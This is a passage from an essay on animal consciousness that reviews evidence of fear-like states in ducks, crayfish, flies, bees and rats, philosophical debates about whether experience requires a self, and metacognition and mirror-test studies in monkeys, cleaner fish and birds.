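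The best evidence that going still can save an animal's life comes from an experiment by Alan Sargeant and Lester Eberhardt, who watched foxes hunt ducks in a pen. All 50 ducks that the foxes seized went still, and 29 (58%) survived. Some survived because the fox put them down and wandered off, others because it hid them under loose plants or went after ducks that were moving. One fox caught a mallard, laid it down and set off towards a second one. The first bird tried to escape, and the fox caught it again. The fox then attacked the second bird, and the first escaped to a pond.

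None of the 50 struggled, so nobody knows how many would have survived if they had. Still, Woodruff thinks immobility offers some protection, and he finds no good evidence that more elaborate displays add any. An eastern hognose snake writhes, defecates and lets its mouth hang open before it goes still. Woodruff found only one published account of a predator facing this display, in which a kingsnake attacked without hesitation and ate the hognose snake.

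The ducks going still fits the claim that an animal can respond to a threat without feeling anything, because the explanation for it doesn't require a feeling. But it doesn't show that the ducks felt nothing, since many people who become unable to move during an assault later describe intense fear.

Woodruff thinks the end of the immobility may be more informative than the beginning. A duck has to choose when to run, and surroundings affect how long animals stay still. He suggests that the decision to run may involve anoetic and perhaps noetic consciousness, but not autonoetic consciousness. Attributing noetic consciousness to a duck would go well beyond LeDoux, who restricts his scheme to mammals and suspects that only primates have noetic consciousness. The timing is more flexible than a fixed reflex, but a duck that unconsciously tracked where the fox was looking could also choose a good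 moment to run.

Woodruff recommends treating fear as an intervening variable in experiments of this kind. Researchers might find, for example, that several threats make a duck stay still longer and that a calming drug shortens the time. They could call whatever links these facts "fear" and use it to predict how the duck will respond to a new threat. The prediction could be correct whether or not the duck felt anything, so a correct prediction wouldn't be evidence that it did.

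### Anxious crayfish and flies

Some invertebrates stay wary long after a threat has gone. In 2014, Pascal Fossat and colleagues gave crayfish electric shocks and then put them in a cross-shaped tank with two bright arms and two dark arms. Unshocked crayfish explored both, but shocked crayfish tended to avoid the light. The shocked crayfish also had more serotonin in their brains, and injecting other crayfish with serotonin made them avoid the light too. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug that reduces anxiety in people, made the shocked crayfish explore normally again.

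Fruit flies show a similar state. William Gibson and colleagues reported in 2015 that flies ran and jumped when a shadow passed overhead. More shadows had a stronger effect, and the flies stayed agitated for some time afterwards. Feeding flies left their food and took longer to return after more shadows. This state gets stronger with the threat, outlasts it and interrupts other behaviour, so it has most of the features that Adolphs and Anderson look for.

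Chittka and colleagues describe related changes in bees. After robotic spiders briefly trapped them on artificial flowers, bumblebees learned to inspect flowers carefully and sometimes fled from safe ones as if they had seen a spider. In other experiments, a simulated attack made bees slower to approach a colour halfway between one that meant food and one that didn't, and an unexpected drop of sugar made them quicker to approach it.

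All this is better evidence of an emotion-like state than a single flinch would be. A crayfish in a new tank isn't just reacting to a shock, because the shocks have stopped. But a state can last and affect many decisions without being felt. The drug's effect shows that crayfish and people share some of the chemistry of anxiety, but it doesn't show that crayfish feel anxious.

Like headless cockroaches, rats with severed spines can learn to stop trying to escape from shocks, even though their brains can't control the affected part of the body. But Chittka and colleagues add that some intact insects recover from this kind of helplessness when given antidepressants, and they doubt that the drugs would help an animal whose brain was disconnected. This suggests that the brain contributes something in intact insects, though not necessarily a feeling.

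### Animals that report an anxious state

Another kind of experiment comes closer to testing how an animal feels. The drug pentylenetetrazol can make people intensely anxious. Researchers have trained rats to press one lever for food after an injection of the drug and another after salt water. Since both levers provide the same food, the rat has to use the drug's effects to choose the right one. Drugs that reduce anxiety make rats less likely to press the pentylenetetrazol lever.

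The researchers then tested the rats under natural stress, without giving them the drug. After an attack by another rat, for example, rats could respond as if they had received the drug. In the 1990s, Carey and Fry used the same method with pigs and proposed it as a way for farm animals to express an anxious state.

This bears most directly on the claim that an animal might not recognise its own fear. A rat that presses the right lever has detected something about its own condition and used it to choose an action that has nothing to do with escaping. It also treats a new situation as similar to the effects of the drug. Rats did not evolve to press a particular lever when anxious, so this isn't a ready-made threat response. LeDoux says that behaviour that depends on cognition is better evidence of consciousness than reflexes and instincts, so by his standard pressing the lever is better evidence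 than freezing.

But the rat needn't understand that it is afraid. It might be responding to a racing heart or tense muscles, just as a person could learn to press a button whenever their pulse reached 100. The drug also has effects besides anxiety, and the rat could be responding to any of them, although it is harder to explain why an attack would produce the same effects.

The animal might not feel the difference. Former opioid addicts worked for doses of morphine they said they couldn't feel, so people may be able to use states they don't notice. Researchers could check this by training people to tell a very small dose of an anxiety-inducing drug from salt water. A rat's correct choice would be weak evidence of feeling if people could choose the right button while insisting that they felt no different, but much more persuasive if people could do it only when they felt something.

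### When is a response evidence of fear?

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that antelopes can feel fear. You then see one freeze when a lion appears. If an antelope that felt fear would freeze 90% of the time, and one that felt nothing would also freeze 90% of the time, you have learned nothing about its feelings and should still think the chance is 50%. If some other behaviour would occur in 80% of antelopes that felt fear and only 20% of those that didn't, seeing it should raise your estimate to

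(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

A response is therefore evidence of fear if an animal is more likely to show it when frightened, even if the animal could also respond that way without fear. In people, sweating at a picture of a snake is weak evidence of fear, because the two tend to occur together, though each can change without the other.

We can't find the two percentages for animals, because we have no independent way to tell which animals are afraid. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* compares rats with people instead. Rats freeze or try to escape when they breathe carbon dioxide, and people who breathe similar amounts report feeling paralysed or wanting to leave the room. This gives some reason to think that the rats feel something similar, but it assumes that rats and people produce the response in the same way, including whatever makes people feel fear. LeDoux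 and Fanselow disagree about whether they do.

A response is evidence of whether an animal is afraid only if fear makes the response more or less likely. A duck going limp doesn't show that it is terrified, because the reflex would work just as well without terror. Explaining the reflex doesn't show that the duck feels nothing either, since people pull their hands away from a hot stove by reflex and still feel the burn.

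## Whether experience needs an "I"

Someone who burns a hand on a stove knows who is in pain. An antelope with a thorn in its leg may feel pain without any thought about whose pain it is. Some philosophers doubt that this is possible, because they think an experience always has a subject and always seems to that subject to be its own. The "I think" problem is how and why experience comes to include a subject who has it. If experience requires such a subject, then animals with no sense of themselves feel nothing, and any explanation of why experience evolved must also explain why selves did.

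### From Descartes to Kant

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes supposed that a powerful demon was deceiving him about everything, including his own body. Even then, he reasoned, he would have to exist to be deceived. He could be certain that he was thinking, and he concluded that he was a thing that thinks.

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and writer of aphorisms, thought Descartes had claimed too much. We say "it is raining" without supposing that something does the raining. Lichtenberg suggested that we should likewise say "it thinks", because a thought shows only that thinking is going on. He allowed that we have to assume an "I" for practical purposes.

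The philosopher Bernard Williams later pointed out a difficulty with this. If there is thirst and there is a sight of water, it doesn't follow that anything is both thirsty and looking at water, and the antelope will drink only if the same animal has both states. So something has to tie the states together, though it could be a brain and need not be a self that the antelope is aware of.

When David Hume looked inwards for a self, he wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, pain or love, and never anything that had them. He concluded that a self is only a bundle of perceptions. His failure to find a self is weaker evidence than it seems, because the self might be what does the looking and so not observe itself, just as an eye doesn't appear in its own field of view. Hume admitted in an appendix that he couldn't explain what holds a bundle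 together.

Immanuel Kant agreed that we never come across the self as an object. But he argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, since a representation I couldn't think of as mine would be nothing to me. Kant requires only that I could have this thought, not that I always do. People absorbed in a film don't keep thinking "I see a car chase", but they could.

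An antelope presumably can't think "I see the grass move". Read strictly, Kant's claim implies that the movement is nothing to the antelope, which would mean the antelope has no experience. On a looser reading, he was describing what it takes for a state to belong to someone who can think "I" and to give that person knowledge of the world, so other creatures might still have feelings. Kant seems to have held the looser view. In a 1789 letter to Marcus Herz, he imagined himself as an animal whose representations followed one another by association and affected its feelings and desires, though it was unaware of its own existence.

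### Four kinds of self-representation

Part of the difficulty is that people use "self" for several things. Fitch and colleagues note that researchers hardly agree on what awareness of oneself requires. An animal might have any of the following:

- **A view from here.** It represents things as near or far and to the left or right, without representing whatever is at the centre.
- **A body told apart from the world.** It distinguishes its own limbs and movements from everything else.
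- **A represented self.** It represents itself as one of the things in the world and can apply new information to that thing.
- **The thought that this state is mine.** It represents one of its own mental states, such as a fear or a memory, as belonging to itself.

Klein and Barron think the bee in their phenomenal interface theory has a view "from here", and they borrow the term *de hinc* for it. They don't think the bee needs a *de se* representation, in which an animal represents itself as a self.

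Telling the body apart from the world takes more work. When a baby grasps a puppet, Newen and Montemayor explain, the baby's brain has to sort the signals it receives into those about the hand and those about the puppet. The brain can make mistakes, as it does in the rubber hand illusion. A researcher strokes a rubber hand that a person can see while also stroking the person's real hand, which is hidden. Many people start to feel the strokes on the rubber hand.

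The philosopher John Perry shows what a represented self adds with an example in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker each time he went round, but he never caught up, and he finally realised that he was the shopper.

Perry saw the store from his own position all along, and he could tell his body from the shelves well enough to steer a cart between them. He also knew that a shopper with a torn sack was making a mess. But Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical* that Perry's beliefs must have changed somehow, because he stopped following the trail. Cohen (2008), in *Perry*, gives the new belief as "I am making a mess". A description of the culprit would not have been enough to stop him, and even "John Perry is making a mess" would have done so only if he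 knew that he was John Perry.

A represented self lets an animal use information about a body in the world to decide what to do with its own. Suppose an antelope has learned that lions attack whichever member of the herd is limping. If the antelope starts to limp, it can use this knowledge only by representing itself as a member of the herd.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever denied in 2013 that there is anything special about "I". A detective can know a lot about a thief and a lot about her neighbour without realising that they are the same person, and discovering this will also change what she does. But she can arrest the neighbour only if she knows where he is relative to her, so whatever she learns about other people has to connect with her own position before she can act on it. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls Perry's own reply to Cappelen and Dever "devastating".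 An animal can do without the word "I" as long as it has some way of representing itself that leads directly to action.

Perry's discovery was about sugar, and he could have made it without thinking about his own mind. To think "this state is mine", he would have had to notice, for example, that he was annoyed. Newen and Montemayor distinguish wanting to go to Hamburg from being aware that you want to. They think only the awareness lets you compare the desire with others and decide to resist it.

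### Higher-order theories

Higher-order theories hold that experience requires a representation of one's own state. The philosopher David Armstrong supported one such theory with the example of a long-distance driver who "comes to" and can't remember the last few miles. The driver must have seen the bends, because the car is still on the road. According to the theory, he saw them without being aware of seeing them, so his seeing wasn't conscious. As with Block's pneumatic drill, someone could instead say that he consciously saw every bend and immediately forgot it.

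In Rosenthal's version, a state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it. That thought is usually unconscious, so it doesn't need a further thought to make it conscious. Its content is roughly "I am seeing a bend", so every experience involves an "I". In Lau's theory, a discriminator marks a signal as reliable, and the mark doesn't have to represent whose signal it is. A theory can therefore require a higher-order representation without requiring a representation of the self.

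The usual objection is that babies and most animals seem to feel pain but can't have thoughts about their own minds. Rosenthal replies that the thoughts can be very simple. A creature that can distinguish itself from everything else has enough of an "I", and it needs only a rough idea of what seeing or hurting is. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended a version in which a state only has to be *available* to higher-order thought, which recalls Kant's "able to". For many years he accepted the implication that most animals feel nothing. But suppose a thirsty antelope and a thirsty person differ only in that the person could have had a thought about the thirst and didn't. It is hard to see why that unused ability should mean that only the person feels thirsty.

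Another objection is that representations can be wrong. Suppose the antelope's brain represents it as being in pain when no pain state exists. Rosenthal says this would be just like being in pain. Block replies that the theory then fails to capture what matters, because an agony that doesn't exist would be as bad as one that does. Rosenthal can answer that conscious experience is a matter of how our mental lives seem to us, so the agony would be just as awful even though the representation is mistaken. But this view makes it harder to explain why experience evolved. If the higher-order thought determines how the pain feels, while the state it is about makes the animal protect its leg, the feeling may contribute little to the protection.

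### Modelling attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that the brain describes itself as conscious because it needs to control its attention. To move an arm well, the brain uses a simplified model that tracks where the arm is and how it will move. In Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain has a similar model of its own attention. An antelope watching the grass might use this model to predict what is likely to distract it and to keep its attention on the grass. With some changes, the same model could help it track what a lion is attending to.

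In Graziano's account, the brain's model of attention leaves out nerve cells and competing signals, because the brain doesn't need those details to control attention. When a person attends to grass, the model describes something without physical parts that takes hold of the grass and makes it vivid. People draw on this description when they say they have an inner awareness of the grass. The full claim "I am aware of the grass" combines models of the self, attention and the grass.

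Graziano compares this with a psychiatric patient who was certain that he had a squirrel in his head. A doctor has to explain how the man's brain arrived at this belief, not how a squirrel got in. Critics reply that anyone who seems to themselves to be in agony really is suffering, so the theory may explain why people say they have experiences without explaining the experiences themselves. This is the old disagreement between Chalmers and Dennett, and Graziano is on Dennett's side.

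If Graziano is right, the evolutionary question has a good answer, because controlling attention is clearly useful. He also cites experiments in which people attend to something without being aware of it, but control their attention less well than when they are aware of it. His theory predicts this, although a weaker signal might also make attention harder to control. In his theory, the model of attention is separate from the model of the self, so an animal might in principle represent that the grass is being attended to without representing who is attending.

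### Is every experience "mine"?

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks higher-order theorists are wrong to look for the self in a thought about oneself. In his view, all experience has a minimal "mineness", or "for-me-ness", which is the way each experience is present to the person who has it. Hume couldn't have found this as one more perception among the others. Zahavi argues that we couldn't recognise an experience as our own by reflecting on it afterwards unless it had already been ours in this way.

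One objection is that this confuses a fact about experiences with a fact about how they feel. Every smile is somebody's smile, but a smile doesn't need an extra ingredient to belong to someone. Similarly, every pain may belong to some animal without seeming to belong to anyone. Zahavi replies that he means a real feature of how experience feels, and that it is easy to miss because it is always there. If so, the best test is to look for experiences that lack it.

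People with depersonalisation say that their thoughts, feelings or bodies don't seem to be their own, or that they seem to be watching themselves from outside. They usually add "as if", because they know that the thoughts and bodies are theirs. Their experiences lack some ordinary feeling of ownership, just as pain lacks its usual unpleasantness for people with pain asymbolia. But depersonalisation is often very distressing, and people who have it know that the distress is their own.

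Some people with schizophrenia go further and say that other people put thoughts into their minds. In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a woman who said that a television presenter's thoughts came into her mind as she looked at the garden. She said the thoughts were in her own mind but denied that she was thinking them. Many philosophers conclude that people with this symptom, called thought insertion, lose the sense of being a thought's author but keep the sense that it occurs in them. One proposal is that the brain fails to predict its own thoughts, much as it might fail to predict the effects of its own movements. Whether or not that proposal is right, the experience still has a subject, the person who reports it.

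Reports of experience with no self at all are a more serious problem for Zahavi. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that there are no selves, only brains that model themselves and don't recognize the model as a model. He has collected more than 500 reports from meditators, some of whom describe being awake and aware with no sense of being anyone. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has studied reports from people who took drugs such as psilocybin, LSD and 5-MeO-DMT. He distinguishes losing track of who one is from losing the sense of having a body or of being in a particular place. These losses can occur separately, but some people report losing all three and still having an experience.

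Zahavi's defenders can ask how anyone could remember such an episode as their own if it hadn't seemed to be theirs at the time. Millière's side can reply that memory might add the owner later. Someone might recall a brilliant light, infer that she must have been the one who saw it, and say "I had no self". This is possible, but if memory can add an owner, it could just as easily have left something out, which makes the reports less reliable. Meditators may also have learned from their teachers what they ought to find.

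Zahavi still has trouble explaining the reports away. He can say that a very thin for-me-ness remained when everything else had gone, but if he can say this about every sincere report of its absence, no report could count against his view. The claim that all experience is "mine" then seems to add little to the claim that it is experience. The case that experience requires I-thoughts or a represented self is weaker still, because people report losing these much more often. But all these people have adult human brains that normally represent a self, so the reports don't show that an animal that has never represented a self can feel anything.

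A view between these two, which Fitch and colleagues attribute to Singer and Damasio, is that signals from inside the body provide the basis for the sense that experiences are one's own. An antelope would then get some sense of ownership along with its hunger and thirst, before it could represent itself as one antelope among others. Humphrey's theory that felt sensations create a self also puts feeling first. On these views, looking for a sophisticated "I" in animals is the wrong way to find out whether they feel.

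### Monkeys that decline memory tests

Still, some animals seem to represent their own mental states. In 2001, the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from a set of four. A correct choice earned a favourite food and a mistake earned nothing. On some trials, the monkeys could decline the test and take a less attractive food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of whether an Arctic fox seeks out missing information, summarises Hampton's results. The monkeys' memory got worse with longer delays, and they declined more tests. But they stayed accurate on the tests they chose to take, even after long delays.

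Suppose a monkey remembers the picture 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right. If it has to take every test, it will be correct on 60% + (40% × 0.25) = 70% of them. If it declines tests at random, it will still be correct on about 70% of those it takes. It can do better only if its choice depends on whether it remembers. A monkey that declined exactly when it had forgotten would get every test it took right. If a correct answer earns its favourite food, worth 1, and declining earns another food, worth 0.5, it would get an average of 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 per trial, compared with 0.7 if it took every test.

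Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before they saw its four pictures, so they weren't just reacting to how hard the pictures looked. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe another possibility, that an animal presses "decline" only because no answer attracts it strongly enough. This is also less likely in Hampton's experiment, because the answers weren't yet on the screen to compete with the decline button.

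Great apes do something similar with less training. When a researcher hides food in one of several tubes, apes look inside more often if they didn't see which tube it went into. If looking takes more effort, they cut down mainly on unnecessary looks. Subias and colleagues think there is now a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes, while the evidence for capuchin monkeys is unclear.

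But being uncertain is different from knowing that one is uncertain. A monkey with a weak memory might feel anxious and avoid the test for that reason, without representing its memory. In studies, monkeys with an impaired area of the prefrontal cortex could still know an answer but behaved as if they didn't, which suggests that judging a memory is a separate process from having one. Hampton (2019) concludes that some of this ability in monkeys appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

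Even if Hampton is right, the monkey may not need an "I". Perry imagined people who never leave their own country or think about anywhere else. They can say "it is raining" without representing where, because it is always the same place. Similarly, a monkey's brain can monitor only its own memory, so a signal can mean "the memory is weak" without representing whose memory it is, just as Lichtenberg's "it thinks" doesn't specify a thinker. The brain would need to represent an owner only if it also kept track of what other monkeys remembered.

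The task also doesn't clearly require experience. A brain could unconsciously compare the strength of a memory with a threshold and use the result to choose a button. Declining a test is good evidence that a monkey represents something about its own state, but it is evidence of experience mainly for those who already accept a higher-order theory.

### Fish and birds in front of mirrors

An animal looking in a mirror is in the position of Perry's shopper. It sees an animal with a mark on its throat and has to realise that the throat is its own. In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees used a mirror to touch marks on their faces, while macaques did not. Many researchers took passing this test as a sign of self-awareness, and for decades only a few large-brained mammals and birds seemed able to pass.

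The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, has passed the mirror test. It eats parasites off other fish, so researchers injected a brown mark that looked like a parasite under the skin of its throat. A wrasse can't touch its own throat, but it can scrape it against the bottom of the tank. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reported that all 14 marked fish scraped their throats, and only when there was a mirror. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) put the total across two studies at 37 out of 38. None of ten fish with a blue or green mark scraped it.

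In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), the primatologist Frans de Waal was not persuaded by the first experiments, partly because the injected mark probably irritated the fish. Rhesus monkeys, which fail the ordinary test, will use a mirror to groom around an implant in their heads, so a sensation on the skin may help an animal connect the image with its body. De Waal also objected that the fish performed a single stereotyped action, whereas chimpanzees use mirrors to inspect their teeth and injuries and to make strange faces.

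Later experiments resolve the objection about irritation. Blue and green marks of the same material didn't cause scraping, though the combination of an itch and a parasite-like spot might still have mattered. To remove the itch, researchers showed unmarked fish a photograph with a brown spot on the throat. The fish scraped their own throats if the photograph was of themselves but not if it was of a stranger, and only if they had used a mirror before. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023), fish that had passed the mirror test also became less aggressive towards photographs of their own face, even on a stranger's body, but kept attacking a stranger's face on their own body. A photograph doesn't move, so the fish can't have been matching its movements with their own.

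Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Most attacked their reflection at first. All nine then made odd movements in front of it, apparently to see whether it would do the same, and six tried to scrape off the mark within two hours. Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish were self-aware before they saw a mirror, since they could hardly have acquired a self so quickly. The fish probably already had some representation of their own bodies, but two hours is also long enough for a fish to learn that its reflection moves whenever it does.

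Kohda and colleagues go further and credit the wrasse with "private" self-awareness. The psychologist Alain Morin uses this term for awareness of things others can't observe, such as one's emotions and motives. A mental picture of one's own face doesn't fit that description, because others can see the face. The photographs are good evidence that wrasse have a represented self, in the sense that they apply what they see in a picture to their own bodies, but they are no evidence that a wrasse knows it is annoyed by the parasite.

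The results in birds are more mixed. Magpies passed the mark test in 2008, but a replication in 2020 found no evidence that they recognised themselves. In *Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) report that Indian house crows also touched their marks, while many other members of the crow family failed. In *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021) found that a few zebra finches seemed to pay more attention to a mark when they could see their reflections, but couldn't rule out ordinary grooming.

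Some birds may need a more suitable test. Roosters call to warn others about hawks but keep quiet when they are alone. In *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023) showed roosters the silhouette of a hawk. The roosters warned another male they could see through a transparent panel, but they didn't warn their own reflection, even when another rooster was hidden behind the mirror. This suggests that they didn't take the reflection for another rooster. It doesn't show that they recognized themselves, because they may have thought the reflection was nothing worth warning.

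Failing a mirror test also shows very little. Maldarelli and Güntürkün cite a study in which only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years passed, compared with 60–85% of Western middle-class children at 20 months. The children who failed surely still had feelings and a sense of themselves.

### What an "I" would do for an animal

Representing the world from its own position lets an animal steer. A baby that can tell its body apart from the world can recognize that the foot it is holding is its own. Neither ability seems to require experience, since a robot vacuum cleaner can steer and people correct for their own eye movements without being aware of it. Both may still shape what an animal experiences, if it experiences anything.

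Representing itself helps an animal more when its own body is part of a problem. De Waal points out that a monkey has to know whether a branch will hold its weight before landing on it, and whether it is strong enough to win a fight before starting one. He also cites elephants that can tell when their bodies are in the way of a task. Daniel Povinelli and John Cant suggested in 1995 that apes came to represent themselves because they were heavy and climbed through trees, where each movement bent the branches they were relying on. That wouldn't explain why a fish that weighs a few grams would represent itself. Kohda and colleagues consider the fish's social life instead. A cleaner wrasse may deal with other fish up to 3,000 times a day, and it has to keep them coming back even though it sometimes cheats them by biting off their protective mucus.

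Kohda and colleagues think the ability may go back to an ancestor of both modern bony fish and land vertebrates, mainly because it appears in such distantly related animals. But so few species have passed the test that the ability could also have evolved several times. Either way, a brain could store its body's size, strength and appearance without feeling anything.

An animal that can think "this state is mine" can question that state. Someone who knows that she is afraid of spiders can discount the fear when she sees a harmless one, and someone who knows that her memory is poor can ask a friend. Newen and Montemayor give the example of someone who keeps holding a very hot plate to impress others with how much pain she can stand. They add that thinking about one's own mind and thinking about other minds use overlapping brain areas. This fits the idea that a brain has to label a belief or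 a fear as *mine* only when it also represents the beliefs and fears of others. If so, the full "I think" may have evolved for social life, long after animals first monitored their own memories.

If animals came to represent their own states as theirs only when they began to think about other minds, then higher-order theories that require an "I", such as Rosenthal's, imply that thirst and pain went unfelt until that point. Rosenthal can avoid this problem by making the "I" so simple that any animal that tells itself apart from the world has one. The only difference between a wrasse that feels and one that doesn't would then be a rough representation of its own mental states. Newen and Montemayor, who think that babies feel pain and pleasure well before they recognise themselves in a mirror at about 18 months, would say that the feeling came first and the "I" made it possible to do more with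 it.
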